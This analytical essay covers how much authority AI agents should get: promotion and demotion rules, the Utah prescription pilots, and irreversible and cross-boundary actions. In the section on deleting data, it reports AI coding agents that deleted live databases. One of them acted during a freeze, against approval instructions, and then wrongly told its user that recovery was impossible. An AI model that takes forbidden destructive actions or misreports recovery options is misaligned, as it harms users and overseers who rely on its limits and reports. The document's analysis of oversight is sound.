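*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) expresses such a rule as a formula for AI agents that do professional work. It also describes software that applies the rule. Weber and Taneja both work for the company Pheo. An agent has separate authority for each skill. It starts by observing, then writes drafts in isolation, then prepares work that a person must approve, and finally acts alone under monitoring.

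The first step up needs only a person's consent after a period of observation. Every later promotion depends on the correction rate, which is the share of outputs in a fixed batch that a person had to correct. The agent moves up if:

- the correction rate is lower than it was three batches earlier;
- the rate is no higher than a set limit;
- enough of the outputs reach a minimum quality score, where a validated way of scoring them exists; and
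- a person has recorded their consent.

Read strictly, the first condition excludes an agent that never needed a correction, because its correction rate cannot fall. Small batches also let an agent qualify by luck. Suppose an agent's true correction rate stays at 4%. With batches of 50 and a limit of 2%, it has a 28% chance of meeting both conditions on corrections at any one check, and a 62% chance of meeting them at least once in three successive checks. With batches of 500, the chance at a single check falls to about 1%.

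Weber and Taneja tested their software in a small pilot with 40 to 60 prompts in each arm. One AI model scored another's answers. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 out of 1 after the software learned a professional's methods. It fell to 0.930 when the prompts moved to a new topic, and recovered when the software changed its approach. They did not promote any agent in the pilot, so it provides no evidence that agents which satisfy the formula are safe to run unsupervised.

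### Automatic demotion

Under the same scheme, the software automatically demotes an agent if the correction rate exceeds a second limit or if the agent's inputs become too unfamiliar. The agent must then meet all the conditions for promotion again, with fresh consent. Making demotion easier than promotion is sensible where people can take over the work, because an unnecessary demotion mostly wastes time.

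The error rate that triggers demotion should be higher than the maximum allowed for promotion, or chance will move a system up and down repeatedly. If a system has a true error rate of 1% and reviewers check batches of 100, a rule that demotes it when the error rate in a batch exceeds 1% will do so after 26% of batches. A 3% limit will do so after only 2%. If the true rate rises to 5%, the 3% limit still has a 74% chance of triggering demotion after the next batch.

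These calculations assume that someone checks every output, but people normally stop doing that once the system acts alone. Suppose it then takes 1,000 actions a month and reviewers check 5% of them. If its error rate rises to 2%, it will make about 20 mistakes a month, but there is a 36% chance that none of them will be among the 50 actions checked.

The response to a rising correction rate should also depend on its cause. Weber and Taneja distinguish three causes. If the agent has got worse, it should be demoted and reviewed more. If the profession's methods have changed, the agent needs new examples to learn from. If the scoring standard has shifted, the standard should be revised and the old scores re-examined.

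Lowering a system's authority also requires staff to review its work. If a system handles 1,000 requests a day and each takes two minutes to check, going back to human approval of every request takes about 33 hours of work a day. A company that has dismissed its reviewers can lower the system's authority only by shutting down much of the service.

### When reviewers miss mistakes

A low correction rate can mean that the system is good or that its reviewers have stopped paying attention. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this weakness, which affects their first condition most because corrections fall over time as reviewers become complacent. If reviewers' attention declined as much as the coding testers' did in Anthropic's experiment, an agent that had not improved would appear to make about 70% fewer mistakes.

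Weber and Taneja recommend checking reviewers with planted errors from time to time. The results can also correct the estimate:

true error rate ≈ correction rate ÷ share of planted errors caught

If reviewers correct 1% of outputs and catch half of the planted errors, the system's real error rate is about 2%. If they catch only 14% of the planted errors, it is about 7%. Both estimates assume that the planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones and that reviewers do not change correct outputs.

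### How much a clean record proves

Even perfect reviewers can learn only so much from a few hundred cases. If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent case, its chance of getting through *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

| Cases without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
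|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A system that would make 1,200 mistakes in 100,000 prescriptions has about a one-in-twenty chance of making none in a 250-case trial. A single mistake in *n* cases raises the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate to about 4.7/*n*, so the organisation would then need about 47,000 cases to show a rate below 1 in 10,000.

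Some operations will never produce that many cases. If the pressure in the gas main drops sharply 40 times a year, 30,000 drops would take 750 years. A clean record cannot rule out mistakes that are rare but very serious, so for these the company has to rely mainly on limits that contain the harm.

### When the record stops applying

The 3/*n* rule assumes that future cases will resemble past ones and that the system stays the same. Updating the model breaks the second assumption. If a company handles 1,000 cases a month and updates its model every month, it never has more than 1,000 cases for the version in use, so live results alone cannot show that the failure rate is below 0.3%. Replaying old cases on the new version can recover some of the lost evidence, but it can't show how people would respond to that version.

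In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) argues that valid evidence about a system can stop applying when conditions change, even if the system does not. For example, tests in calm markets may justify letting an agent trade on its own, but not during a crash. Shajari's design would then restrict the agent to smaller trades or to recommendations, and would reject any order approved before the change but not yet carried out. The same precaution would stop a valve command still queued when the gas company reduced the system's authority. Shajari tested the design only in simulated trading.

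Organisations often start with easy cases, which is safer but makes the system's record look better than it should. Suppose 5% of cases are hard, and the system fails on a tenth of those and on none of the rest. Its overall failure rate is 0.5%. If the first 1,000 cases are all easy, it will pass without a failure, and the 3/*n* rule will give an upper limit of 0.3% for the failure rate. The organisation can avoid this error by counting hard cases separately and promoting the system only for the kinds of case it has handled.

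### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has used a ladder of this kind to let AI renew prescriptions, which the law normally reserves for licensed professionals. The state agreed not to enforce some of its licensing rules against Doctronic, a health technology company, for 12 months. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The service opened to patients in January 2026.

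A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The AI checks a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose. The agreement set three phases:

| Phase | Cases | Physicians' review |
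|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

In every phase, the AI has to refer a case to a physician if the information conflicts, the case is too complex, or the patient may be having complications from the drug. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

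The agreement limited the AI to a list of 192 drugs. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the memorandum proposed extra checks for several drugs on the list, including questions about bleeding before each refill and up-to-date laboratory results for the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban.

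The agreement named measures such as how often physicians agreed with the AI, but set no figure that the AI had to reach before it gained more authority. The state could cancel the agreement at any time, but no drop in performance would automatically return the AI to full review.

#### The first results

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before deciding on the rest. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% too cautious.

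When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two found renewal appropriate for 97% of the AI's recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Because the second physician reviewed only cases in which the first had hesitated, this step could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The 91% figure is the better measure of how often a single reviewer would have approved the AI's decision.

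According to slides Utah prepared for its medical board, physicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect differences between doctors. But the physicians worked for Doctronic, the sample was small, and they judged each case on information the AI had gathered. If a patient had failed to mention a new illness and the AI had not asked the right question, the physician and the AI could have agreed on a wrong renewal.

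About three months after the launch, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. An outside security test found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, but the state thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

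#### The medical board's objection

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board wrote to the state asking it to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that renewing a prescription requires a fresh look at the patient to adjust doses and check for side effects and interactions. The board's head, Alan Smith, said members learned of the programme from news reports of its launch, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). That article dates the letter to March, but the state's reply dates it to 20 April.

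The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every renewal. That was a good reason to continue phase one, but the board was mainly worried about phase two, when the AI could renew prescriptions without a physician. For that phase, the state promised only that the AI would first have to show consistent safety and that physicians would review renewals soon after they were issued.

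The dispute led the state to set up a joint working group with the board and start an independent evaluation. The state also took flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines, off the list. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also proposed removing a clause in Doctronic's terms of service that denied liability for malpractice.

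#### Conflicting accounts of the phases

Press and legal accounts of the phases differ because the state changed the rule. The signed agreement counted 250 patients in total. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group, though the state must still approve the move. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by the law firm Dinsmore, says physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and about 10% after that.

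Requiring 250 renewals in each drug class, instead of 250 in total, makes the evidence much stronger. It also prevents the system from gaining more authority over blood thinners because of its record with allergy tablets. The original list has nine classes. If 250 renewals were spread evenly across them, each class would have about 28, and a record with no failures would put an upper limit of about 10% on the failure rate for that class. With 250 renewals in each class and no failures, the limit is 1.2%.

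In phase two, the agreement requires physicians to review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, and the state's list of changes does not include that requirement. Sampling of 5–10% applies in phase three. Fierce Healthcare's report that the company will sample 10% of cases in phase two therefore conflicts with the agreement.

Phase one is the last phase on record. ABC News reports that in July 2026 physicians were still reviewing every refill and Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon. The original agreement expired in October, and any continuation required a new decision. The state's FAQ, which already covers pilots approved that autumn, lists neither an extension of Doctronic's agreement nor a later phase.

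#### The newer pilots

Utah set thresholds for physician agreement in its second refill pilot, which is with Legion Health and covers only psychiatric drugs for long-term use. Physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would have missed the first threshold, as would its 97% rate after a second review, though its drugs were more varied.

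Passing either threshold still leaves some doubt about a system's true disagreement rate. A system could pass the first with four disagreements in 250, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%. Nine in 1,000 would pass the second, with an upper limit of about 1.6%.

*Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the state announced three more pilots in October 2026, all of which could eventually run without human review. August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design exercise plans for pelvic floor therapy. Neither had begun by 8 October. The third, Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic because its AI can issue a patient's first prescription, though only for creams and other topical treatments for acne that is not severe.

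Nolla's stages are shorter. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, then review prescriptions daily for the next 500 patients after the AI issues them, then check a weekly sample, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). For pilots that start new treatment, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires at least 95% agreement between physicians and the AI before promotion. The AI must also have caught every condition that should make it stop, such as pregnancy, across "hundreds of cases". If each patient is one case, Nolla's first 100 patients are too few to meet this requirement.

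The 95% threshold is lower than Legion's, although choosing a treatment takes more judgement than renewing one. The lower risk of harm may justify the difference, since a poor choice of acne cream is easier to correct than a missed sign of mania. These pilots also include automatic demotion, which Doctronic's agreement lacked. After a severe adverse event, the company must report to the state within 24 hours and return to full review by physicians.

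### Driverless permits in California

California also grants authority in stages, with separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and offering them to the public. A company has to apply for each permit, so it does not advance automatically because of a good record.

The state can also take back part of what it has granted. In October 2023 it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a competitor of Waymo, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit, but it still let Cruise test with a safety driver. The state's later ban on Waymo's cars covered only freeways. A regulator that can withdraw permission for one kind of road has less reason to delay than one that can only close the whole service.

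### Pressure to promote

A company usually gains from giving its system more authority before anyone knows whether the change was justified. Doctronic charges patients $4 for a renewal, according to Dinsmore. If a physician costs $120 an hour and spends two minutes reviewing each renewal, the review costs as much as the fee. Doctronic has also raised $65 million in under a year, partly for "earning the right to do more with AI in medicine", as it wrote in *The Status Quo Is the Biggest Risk*.

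Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of the company, told Fierce Healthcare that it could tune the system to approve more drugs after physicians found some escalations too cautious. His co-founder, Matt Pavelle, hoped to add injectable drugs once the system had proved safe. Fewer escalations would help patients if the physicians were right. But the extra approvals would be borderline cases that the AI had been sending to physicians, so its record of approving easier cases would not cover them. The state has said it welcomes overcaution in a new system and is not rushing to reduce it.

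Michelle Mello of Stanford warns that a vendor may make large changes to a tool after adoption with less scrutiny than the tool first received, TechTarget reports. Her March commentary also criticised the limited evidence before launch and the lack of plans for an independent evaluation, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Utah has since begun such an evaluation.

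Delay can also harm patients. Doctronic argues that the greater danger is patients going without medicine, and cites an estimate that 125,000 people die each year in the United States because they don't take their medication as prescribed. That figure covers every reason for not taking it, including side effects and personal choice. Pavelle himself attributes only about 30% of the problem to difficulties in getting a prescription, including its cost. Patients could already renew online in phase one, so promotion would save them only the wait for a physician's review. It is unknown how many deaths that would prevent.

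The state is not wholly neutral either, because the office that approves each phase must foster innovation as well as protect the public. The state's licensing division must also sign each agreement, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it verifies the key figures that companies report. It could also have physicians who do not work for the company review a random share of cases, including those the first reviewer approved. Those physicians would gain nothing from the system's promotion, and they could find mistakes that the AI and the company's physicians had missed.

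## Irreversible actions

Promotion rules deal with how often a system is wrong, but its authority should also depend on whether anyone can repair the damage from its mistakes. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects within a time and at a cost that the people affected can bear.

### Time, cost and the people affected

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) points out that any loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. Decisions about an AI's authority need a narrower test of whether someone can repair the damage soon enough and cheaply enough.

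Suppose an AI system on a power grid cuts off a house for three hours. The grid company can restore the supply with one command, and most households would lose very little. But if someone in the house depends on a ventilator with a two-hour battery, the power comes back an hour too late. An eight-hour battery would keep the same person safe. The commands to cut and restore power are the same in every case, so the company cannot tell from them alone whether the action is reversible.

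The cost also depends on who bears it. A freezer full of spoiled food is a trivial expense for the company but may be a large part of a household's monthly budget.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that developers describe the consequences of an undo as well as the command that performs it. Restoring an old file does not withdraw software that the company has already released, and cancelling a command does not remove data that an agent has already copied.

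### Deleting data with and without a backup

In July 2025, an AI coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was testing the agent. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. According to Fortune (2025), the agent did this during a freeze on all changes and despite instructions not to proceed without human approval.

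The agent then wrongly reported that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved version, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data anyway. The Stack pointed out that, according to Replit's documentation, a rollback included database changes. Lemkin could have lost the data by accepting the agent's answer, even though the deletion was reversible. After an accident like this, users should check the documentation or ask the provider instead of relying on the agent that caused it.

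Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and starting work on a planning-only mode for the agent. The instruction to the agent had failed, but the saved copy still worked. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a proposal for limiting the autonomy of AI in software security, concludes that reversibility was the boundary that mattered.

In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS. Tom's Hardware reports that the cloud provider, Railway, at first seemed unable to recover the database or its backups, but later restored the data, apparently in full. Railway keeps offsite copies in case of hardware failures and natural disasters, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. A customer may not know whether a deletion is reversible, because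 that can depend on what the provider has kept.

In another case that ended less well, an AI agent reportedly deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The backup system had failed, so the producers had to edit the whole season again from the raw footage, repeating months of work. The broadcaster, TV4, attributed the accident to "the human factor" and not to AI.

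### Degrees of reversibility

Many actions can be only partly undone. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five classes of AI agent actions and suggest a level of authority for each.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | Reading a file | Act alone |
| R1 | Someone can restore the earlier state exactly | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then report |
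| R2 | A further step can make up for it at a known, limited cost | Placing an order with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Shutting down a service | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nobody can reverse it or make up for it | Sending a confidential document to an outsider | Never act alone |

Waghmare and Sufi place an action in R1 only if there is a full record of the earlier state, whoever is responsible for the action can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A backup cannot meet the last condition once a customer has read a mistaken message.

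Restoring the earlier state can also destroy later work. In one experiment, a second writer changed a different paragraph after an agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy erased the second writer's change in all four test files. Merging the versions instead removed only the agent's edit. When both edits affected the same line, the merging program left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

Small differences in circumstances can change an action's class. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab containing unsaved text and reopened it, Chromium and Firefox restored the text in plain text boxes, but Safari did not. All three lost text in a more elaborate editor. These were small tests on artificial examples, but they show why an organisation cannot classify "close the tab" without knowing which browser and editor are in use.

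People can also disagree about an action's class. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can use, and put 115 of them in R4. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels with help from AI, 75 of the new ratings matched the originals and 67 were higher, meaning harder to reverse. Some differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could undo it. An organisation that uses these classes should write down its assumptions and test whether recovery works.

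### The value of waiting

The argument for keeping irreversible actions with people has two premises: that waiting keeps options open while information arrives, and that a person can add information or judgement the system lacks.

Economists worked out the value of waiting in two 1974 papers, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest. The owner can preserve the forest this year and still clear it for farming next year, but cannot get the original forest back after clearing it. If research may soon show that the forest contains valuable genetic material, clearing it now gives up the chance to use that knowledge. The quasi-option value is the value of the information gained by waiting.

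The same reasoning applies to an AI system that protects computers. Suppose it suspects that an intruder has put malicious software on a server with no backup. Wiping the server would remove the software but permanently destroy the data. Wiping it now would bring a net gain of 10 if the threat is real and a net loss of 20 if it is not. A scan would show in an hour whether the threat is real, but a real intruder would do some damage in that time, so wiping the server then would gain only 8. If the scan finds nothing, the server stays as it is and the result is 0.

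If the threat is real with probability *p*, the average results are:

- wipe now: 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 20
- wait for the scan: 8*p*

Wiping now and waiting have the same average gain when *p* is 20/22, so waiting is better until the threat is about 91% likely. If the only choice were between wiping now and never wiping, wiping the server would be worth it once the threat was more than 67% likely. At 80%, for example, wiping now gains 4 on average, but waiting gains 6.4.

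The threshold is high because a mistaken wipe does so much damage. If a backup reduced that loss from 20 to 3, wiping now would be better once the threat was more than 60% likely. The threshold also falls when delay does more harm. With no backup, if the gain after an hour were 2 instead of 8, the threshold would be about 71%.

Waiting is useful only if it leads to a better decision. If the scan could not distinguish a real threat from a false alarm, an hour's delay would reduce the benefit of wiping the server without helping anyone decide whether to wipe it. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, also notes that delay can mean missing the best time to act.

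### What a person adds

In this example, the scan settles the question without anyone's help. The value of waiting is therefore a reason to delay, but the case for a human decision also requires that a person know or judge something the system does not.

Suppose the threat is 50% likely and the company can choose what to wait for. Each check takes an hour.

| Arrangement | Average result |
|---|---|
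| Wipe now | −5 |
| Never wipe | 0 |
| Wait for a scan that is always right | 4 |
| Wait for a person who is right nine times in ten | 2.6 |
| Wait for a person who approves every request | −6 |

A reviewer who is usually right gives a much better result than no check, but a worse one than a perfect scan. If the reviewer approves everything, the result is worse than wiping the server immediately, because the company suffers the delay and learns nothing.

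A person is most useful when they can get information that the system cannot. For example, an engineer might call the team that owns a server and learn that a suspicious program on it is a test the team started that morning.

People also have a role when the hard part is choosing the goal. A scan can show whether a server is infected, but not whether the company should sacrifice a year of research data to protect its payment system. Ghanem argues that automatic checks compare a result with a stated requirement, while the people responsible for the system must decide whether the requirement is right.

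The person's mistakes also need to differ from the system's. Ghanem proposes measuring this with a ratio:

*ρ* = share of the system's own errors that the checker misses ÷ share of independently planted errors that the checker misses

If an engineer misses 10% of planted errors but 40% of the system's own, the ratio is 4, which means that the engineer tends to have the same blind spots as the system. A ratio of 1 would indicate independent mistakes. Ghanem expects the ratio to rise when people see the system's answer before forming their own view, but has not tested this. The same measure works for an automatic checker, which may be more independent than a person if it works differently from the system.

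People make mistakes too, and the evidence on supervised mode shows that they can miss most dangerous requests. If the engineer approved every justified wipe but stopped only 14% of the mistaken ones, the average result in the example would be −4.6, barely better than wiping the server without asking. But a person who can only approve or refuse requests cannot start a harmful action that the system has not proposed. If an action can safely wait, mistakenly refusing it usually causes a delay, while correctly refusing it may prevent permanent damage. This supports requiring approval when people catch enough errors to justify the delay.

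### When doing nothing is irreversible

Inaction can also cause permanent harm. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where a government may spend money it cannot recover if it acts, but may allow irreversible warming if it waits. In the server example, suppose a real intruder would use the hour to do permanent damage worth 30, and wiping the server afterwards would no longer help. Waiting would then be worth −30*p*, and wiping now would be better once the threat was more than one-third likely.

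When in doubt, the value of waiting is therefore a reason to choose whichever option keeps more options open, which is not always doing nothing. Disconnecting the server from the network, for example, might stop the intruder while preserving the data for the scan. If no such option exists and the harm would come before a person could answer, the organisation has to decide in advance what the system may do.

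### When small actions add up

An organisation that asks for approval only before obviously irreversible actions can miss harm that builds up from smaller ones. Suppose a system takes 1,000 actions, each with a 0.1% chance of causing lasting harm. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one lasting harm is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

A person who reviews actions one at a time might approve them all because each looks safe enough, even when their risks add up. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes an "irreversibility budget" for military AI agents. Each action receives a score from 0 to 1, and when the total reaches the commander's limit, the agent must stop until a person authorises it to continue. If the scores were probabilities of lasting harm, a budget of 0.05 would allow 50 actions at 0.1% each, with about a 5% chance of at least one lasting harm.

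Sahoo also proposes a shared budget for groups. In an invented scenario, eight surveillance drones each have a budget of 5, or 40 in total, but the group's limit is 25, so the drones may have to stop before any of them has used up its own budget.

A budget depends on accurate scores. The total also doesn't account for actions that are safe separately but harmful together, so the person who renews a budget needs to review the combined effects of the actions so far as well as the total.

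### Five criteria for setting the limit

Ghanem combines reversibility with four other criteria to set the maximum authority for an action: how much harm a mistake would do, how quickly someone must act, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the decision. The scale has five levels. At L0, a person does the work. At L1 the system advises, at L2 it needs approval for each action, at L3 it acts alone within limits while a person can intervene, and at L4 it acts without supervision.

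The table applies the criteria to three actions by a cybersecurity system. Ghanem gives the maximum for blocking an address and retraining a detector, and the other entries follow one reasonable reading of the definitions.

| Criterion | Block an internet address for an hour | Wipe a server with no backup | Retrain the software that detects intruders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | Low: some users may lose access | High: the data are lost | High: the software may miss later attacks |
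| Reversibility | High: the block expires automatically | Low | Mixed: engineers can restore the old version, but not undo missed attacks |
| Time-criticality | High: an attack may take seconds | Low: an hour's wait is acceptable | Low |
| Verifiability | Moderate: logs show who was blocked | High: a separate scan can confirm the threat | Moderate: an outside team can test it |
| Exposure to attack | High: attackers can disguise their address | High: attackers can create false signs of infection | High: attackers can corrupt the training data |
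| Maximum authority | L3, acts alone within limits | L2, a person approves | The person accountable for the system decides, then L2 |

If no independent scan were available, the system could only advise on wiping the server, because the potential harm is high and nobody could verify the threat. Even a reversible action may need a human decision. Engineers can undo the detector's retraining in minutes by reinstalling the old version, but Ghanem still leaves the decision to retrain with people because an attacker who corrupts the detector could weaken every later check that uses it.

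The rule is unclear about irreversible actions that are urgent but easy to verify. Its conditions for L3 would allow them, because when there is no time to involve a person, an action needs only to be reversible or to have a good independent check. But Ghanem defines L3 as covering reversible actions with limited consequences. An organisation adopting the framework would have to resolve this conflict itself.

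Ghanem leaves each organisation to decide what counts as "high" or "low", so two companies could give the same action different limits. The framework has not been tested in an experiment, and it covers only software security. Ghanem says that physical systems, where damage often can't be undone, would need separate treatment. A company could use the five questions to think about a gas valve, but the same thresholds might not be safe.

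### Making actions reversible

An organisation can sometimes make an action reversible instead of deciding who should authorise it. Ghanem would let a system disconnect a live server without approval only if the company has tested an automatic way to reconnect it.

#### Staging

With staging, a system prepares its changes in a separate copy, and nothing takes effect until the whole task passes a check. Chen, Dong and colleagues built software that does this for AI agents (*Cordon*, 2026). It changes files in a shadow copy and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. If the task passes, the software applies the changes and sends the messages; otherwise, it discards both.

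Checking the whole task can reveal a problem that no single step shows. Suppose an agent reads a log containing a password, summarises the log and posts the summary to colleagues. Each step is normal, but together they may reveal the password, and once the summary is sent, the software cannot make colleagues forget it. In 45 risky tasks, Chen and colleagues found that methods based on existing defences stopped 14 harmful outcomes before they took effect, while the Cordon software stopped all 45. The researchers chose the tasks themselves, so Cordon may do less well on problems they did not anticipate.

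#### Delays

A delay gives people time to cancel an action before it becomes permanent. Tom's Hardware reports that after the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended its policy of waiting 48 hours before permanently deleting data. The delay helps only if someone notices in time, so the provider should alert the owner immediately and prevent the agent from cutting the waiting period short.

#### Backups

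A backup has to be complete, recent and out of the agent's reach. Waghmare and Sufi require confirmation that the copy exists before the action begins. If the copying fails, they treat the action as having no backup. The Swedish television case shows why a company should also practise restoring its data. Otherwise, it may not discover that a backup has failed until it needs the data.

Users also need to know what a recovery will not fix. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes an undo screen that previews which steps the software can restore and marks the effects it cannot reverse, such as a completed payment.

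#### Partial execution

A company can also carry out a small part of an action first and check the result. Suppose it wants to install new software on 1,000 valve controllers, and a faulty update could permanently disable them. If it starts with 10, it can lose at most 10 before it stops.

But a small first batch can miss rare faults. If the update disables one controller in 100, a batch of 10 has only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem. A batch of 300 has about a 95% chance but would destroy three controllers on average. The company can limit the damage by testing on spare controllers first, and by using valves that crews can still operate by hand for the first live batch.

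## Decisions that cross a boundary of authority

Backups and staged changes work best when an organisation controls everything its action affects. A decision crosses a boundary of authority when it affects people, territory or systems over which the organisation running the AI has no authority. For example, a dam's operator can close a gate again within minutes, but cannot go into a town downstream and repair the flooded houses.

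### Three kinds of boundary

Some boundaries lie between organisations. A gas company that closes a valve may shut down another company's power station. Other boundaries lie between territories, as when one county releases water that floods the next. Boundaries also exist between connected technical systems, such as neighbouring power grids, where a fault on one side quickly changes the flow of electricity on the other.

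One action can cross boundaries between companies, counties and electricity grids, but each boundary needs a different safeguard. A contract can settle what one company may do to another. A county needs legal powers before it can give orders to another county's residents. Connected grids also need physical limits on how much electricity can pass between them.

Almost every action affects outsiders a little, so the definition could cover too much. A driverless taxi slows the cars behind it, but the law lets any driver do that. A useful test is whether the organisation's own staff would need someone else's permission to cause the same effect, in which case the AI system needs it too.

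### The argument from limits of delegation

The argument against letting an AI system make these decisions alone is that an organisation cannot delegate authority it does not hold, knows least about the effects on the other side of the boundary, and cannot undo those effects on its own.

An organization cannot delegate authority it does not have. If a county's engineers may not close a road in the next county, the county cannot authorize its software to close it. A good performance record doesn't change this, because it is evidence only of the software's capability.

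An organisation's sensors and records often stop at its boundary, and a model that works on one side may not work on the other. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review by European science academies, warns that a flood-forecasting system can do well in one river basin and fail in another with different hydrology or fewer sensors. Sharing data can reduce this problem. During the 2021 floods in western Europe, for example, a company based in France supplied predictive analytics to regional authorities in Germany. Supplying this information gave the company no power over anyone in Germany.

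Better data does not give a system authority it lacks. Suppose opening a dam's gates would prevent $10 million of damage in the district around the reservoir and cause $4 million of damage in the district downstream. A system that counted only the damage around the reservoir would open the gates, even if the downstream damage were $12 million. Data from both districts would correct that mistake. But when the downstream damage is $4 million, opening the gates saves $6 million overall while the people downstream bear a loss for the benefit of others, and even perfect data would not change that. The saving gives the two districts a reason to make a deal, perhaps with compensation, but it does not entitle one district to impose the loss on the other.

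The premise about repair concerns what the dam's operator can do in practice. To repair damage downstream, the operator needs the other district's permission and its knowledge of who needs help. An agreement with that district to share crews and pay for damage would help more than a better forecast.

A person in the dam's control room has no more authority downstream than the software does. Requiring human approval therefore addresses legitimacy only if it involves someone who can act for the downstream district. The operator might telephone the district, hear that a school beside the river is sheltering evacuees, and agree to release the water later. SAPEA considers AI unable to build the trust and relationships that such coordination needs.

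### Power grids that already share reserves automatically

European power grids seem to be a counterexample, because software moves reserves across national borders all day without a person approving each transfer. Supply and demand on a grid have to match continuously, so grid operators pay power stations and other providers to stand ready to change their output. A platform called PICASSO selects the cheapest combination of their offers across the participating countries. It repeats the calculation every four seconds, according to *European balancing platforms frequently asked questions* from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. ENTSO-E (2025) estimates that this makes about 7.8 million calculations a year.

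Suppose Austria is short of 100 megawatts. German providers offer power at €60 per megawatt-hour and Austrian providers at €90, but the lines between the countries have room for only 70 megawatts. The platform would select 70 megawatts from Germany and 30 from Austria. If an operator then cut that limit to 20 megawatts to protect its grid, the platform would select 20 from Germany and 80 from Austria.

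The exchange crosses every kind of boundary, but the organisations whose authority it needs have agreed to it. ENTSO-E's *PICASSO* cites a 2017 EU regulation as the exchange's legal basis. According to the Austrian operator APG, each operator remains responsible for buying and activating its own reserves. Under the rules published by ACER (2025), the EU agency for energy regulators, the algorithm must keep within the limits at each border. Operators also supply the data about their own areas, so much of the premise about information does not apply here.

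PICASSO shows that automated decisions can legitimately cross borders, but it needs only optimisation software, so it does not show that an AI agent would make those decisions well. ENTSO-E (2023) reported that the platform completed more than 11 million calculations with 100% availability in its first year and a half. Availability measures only whether the platform was running, not how many transfers caused problems.

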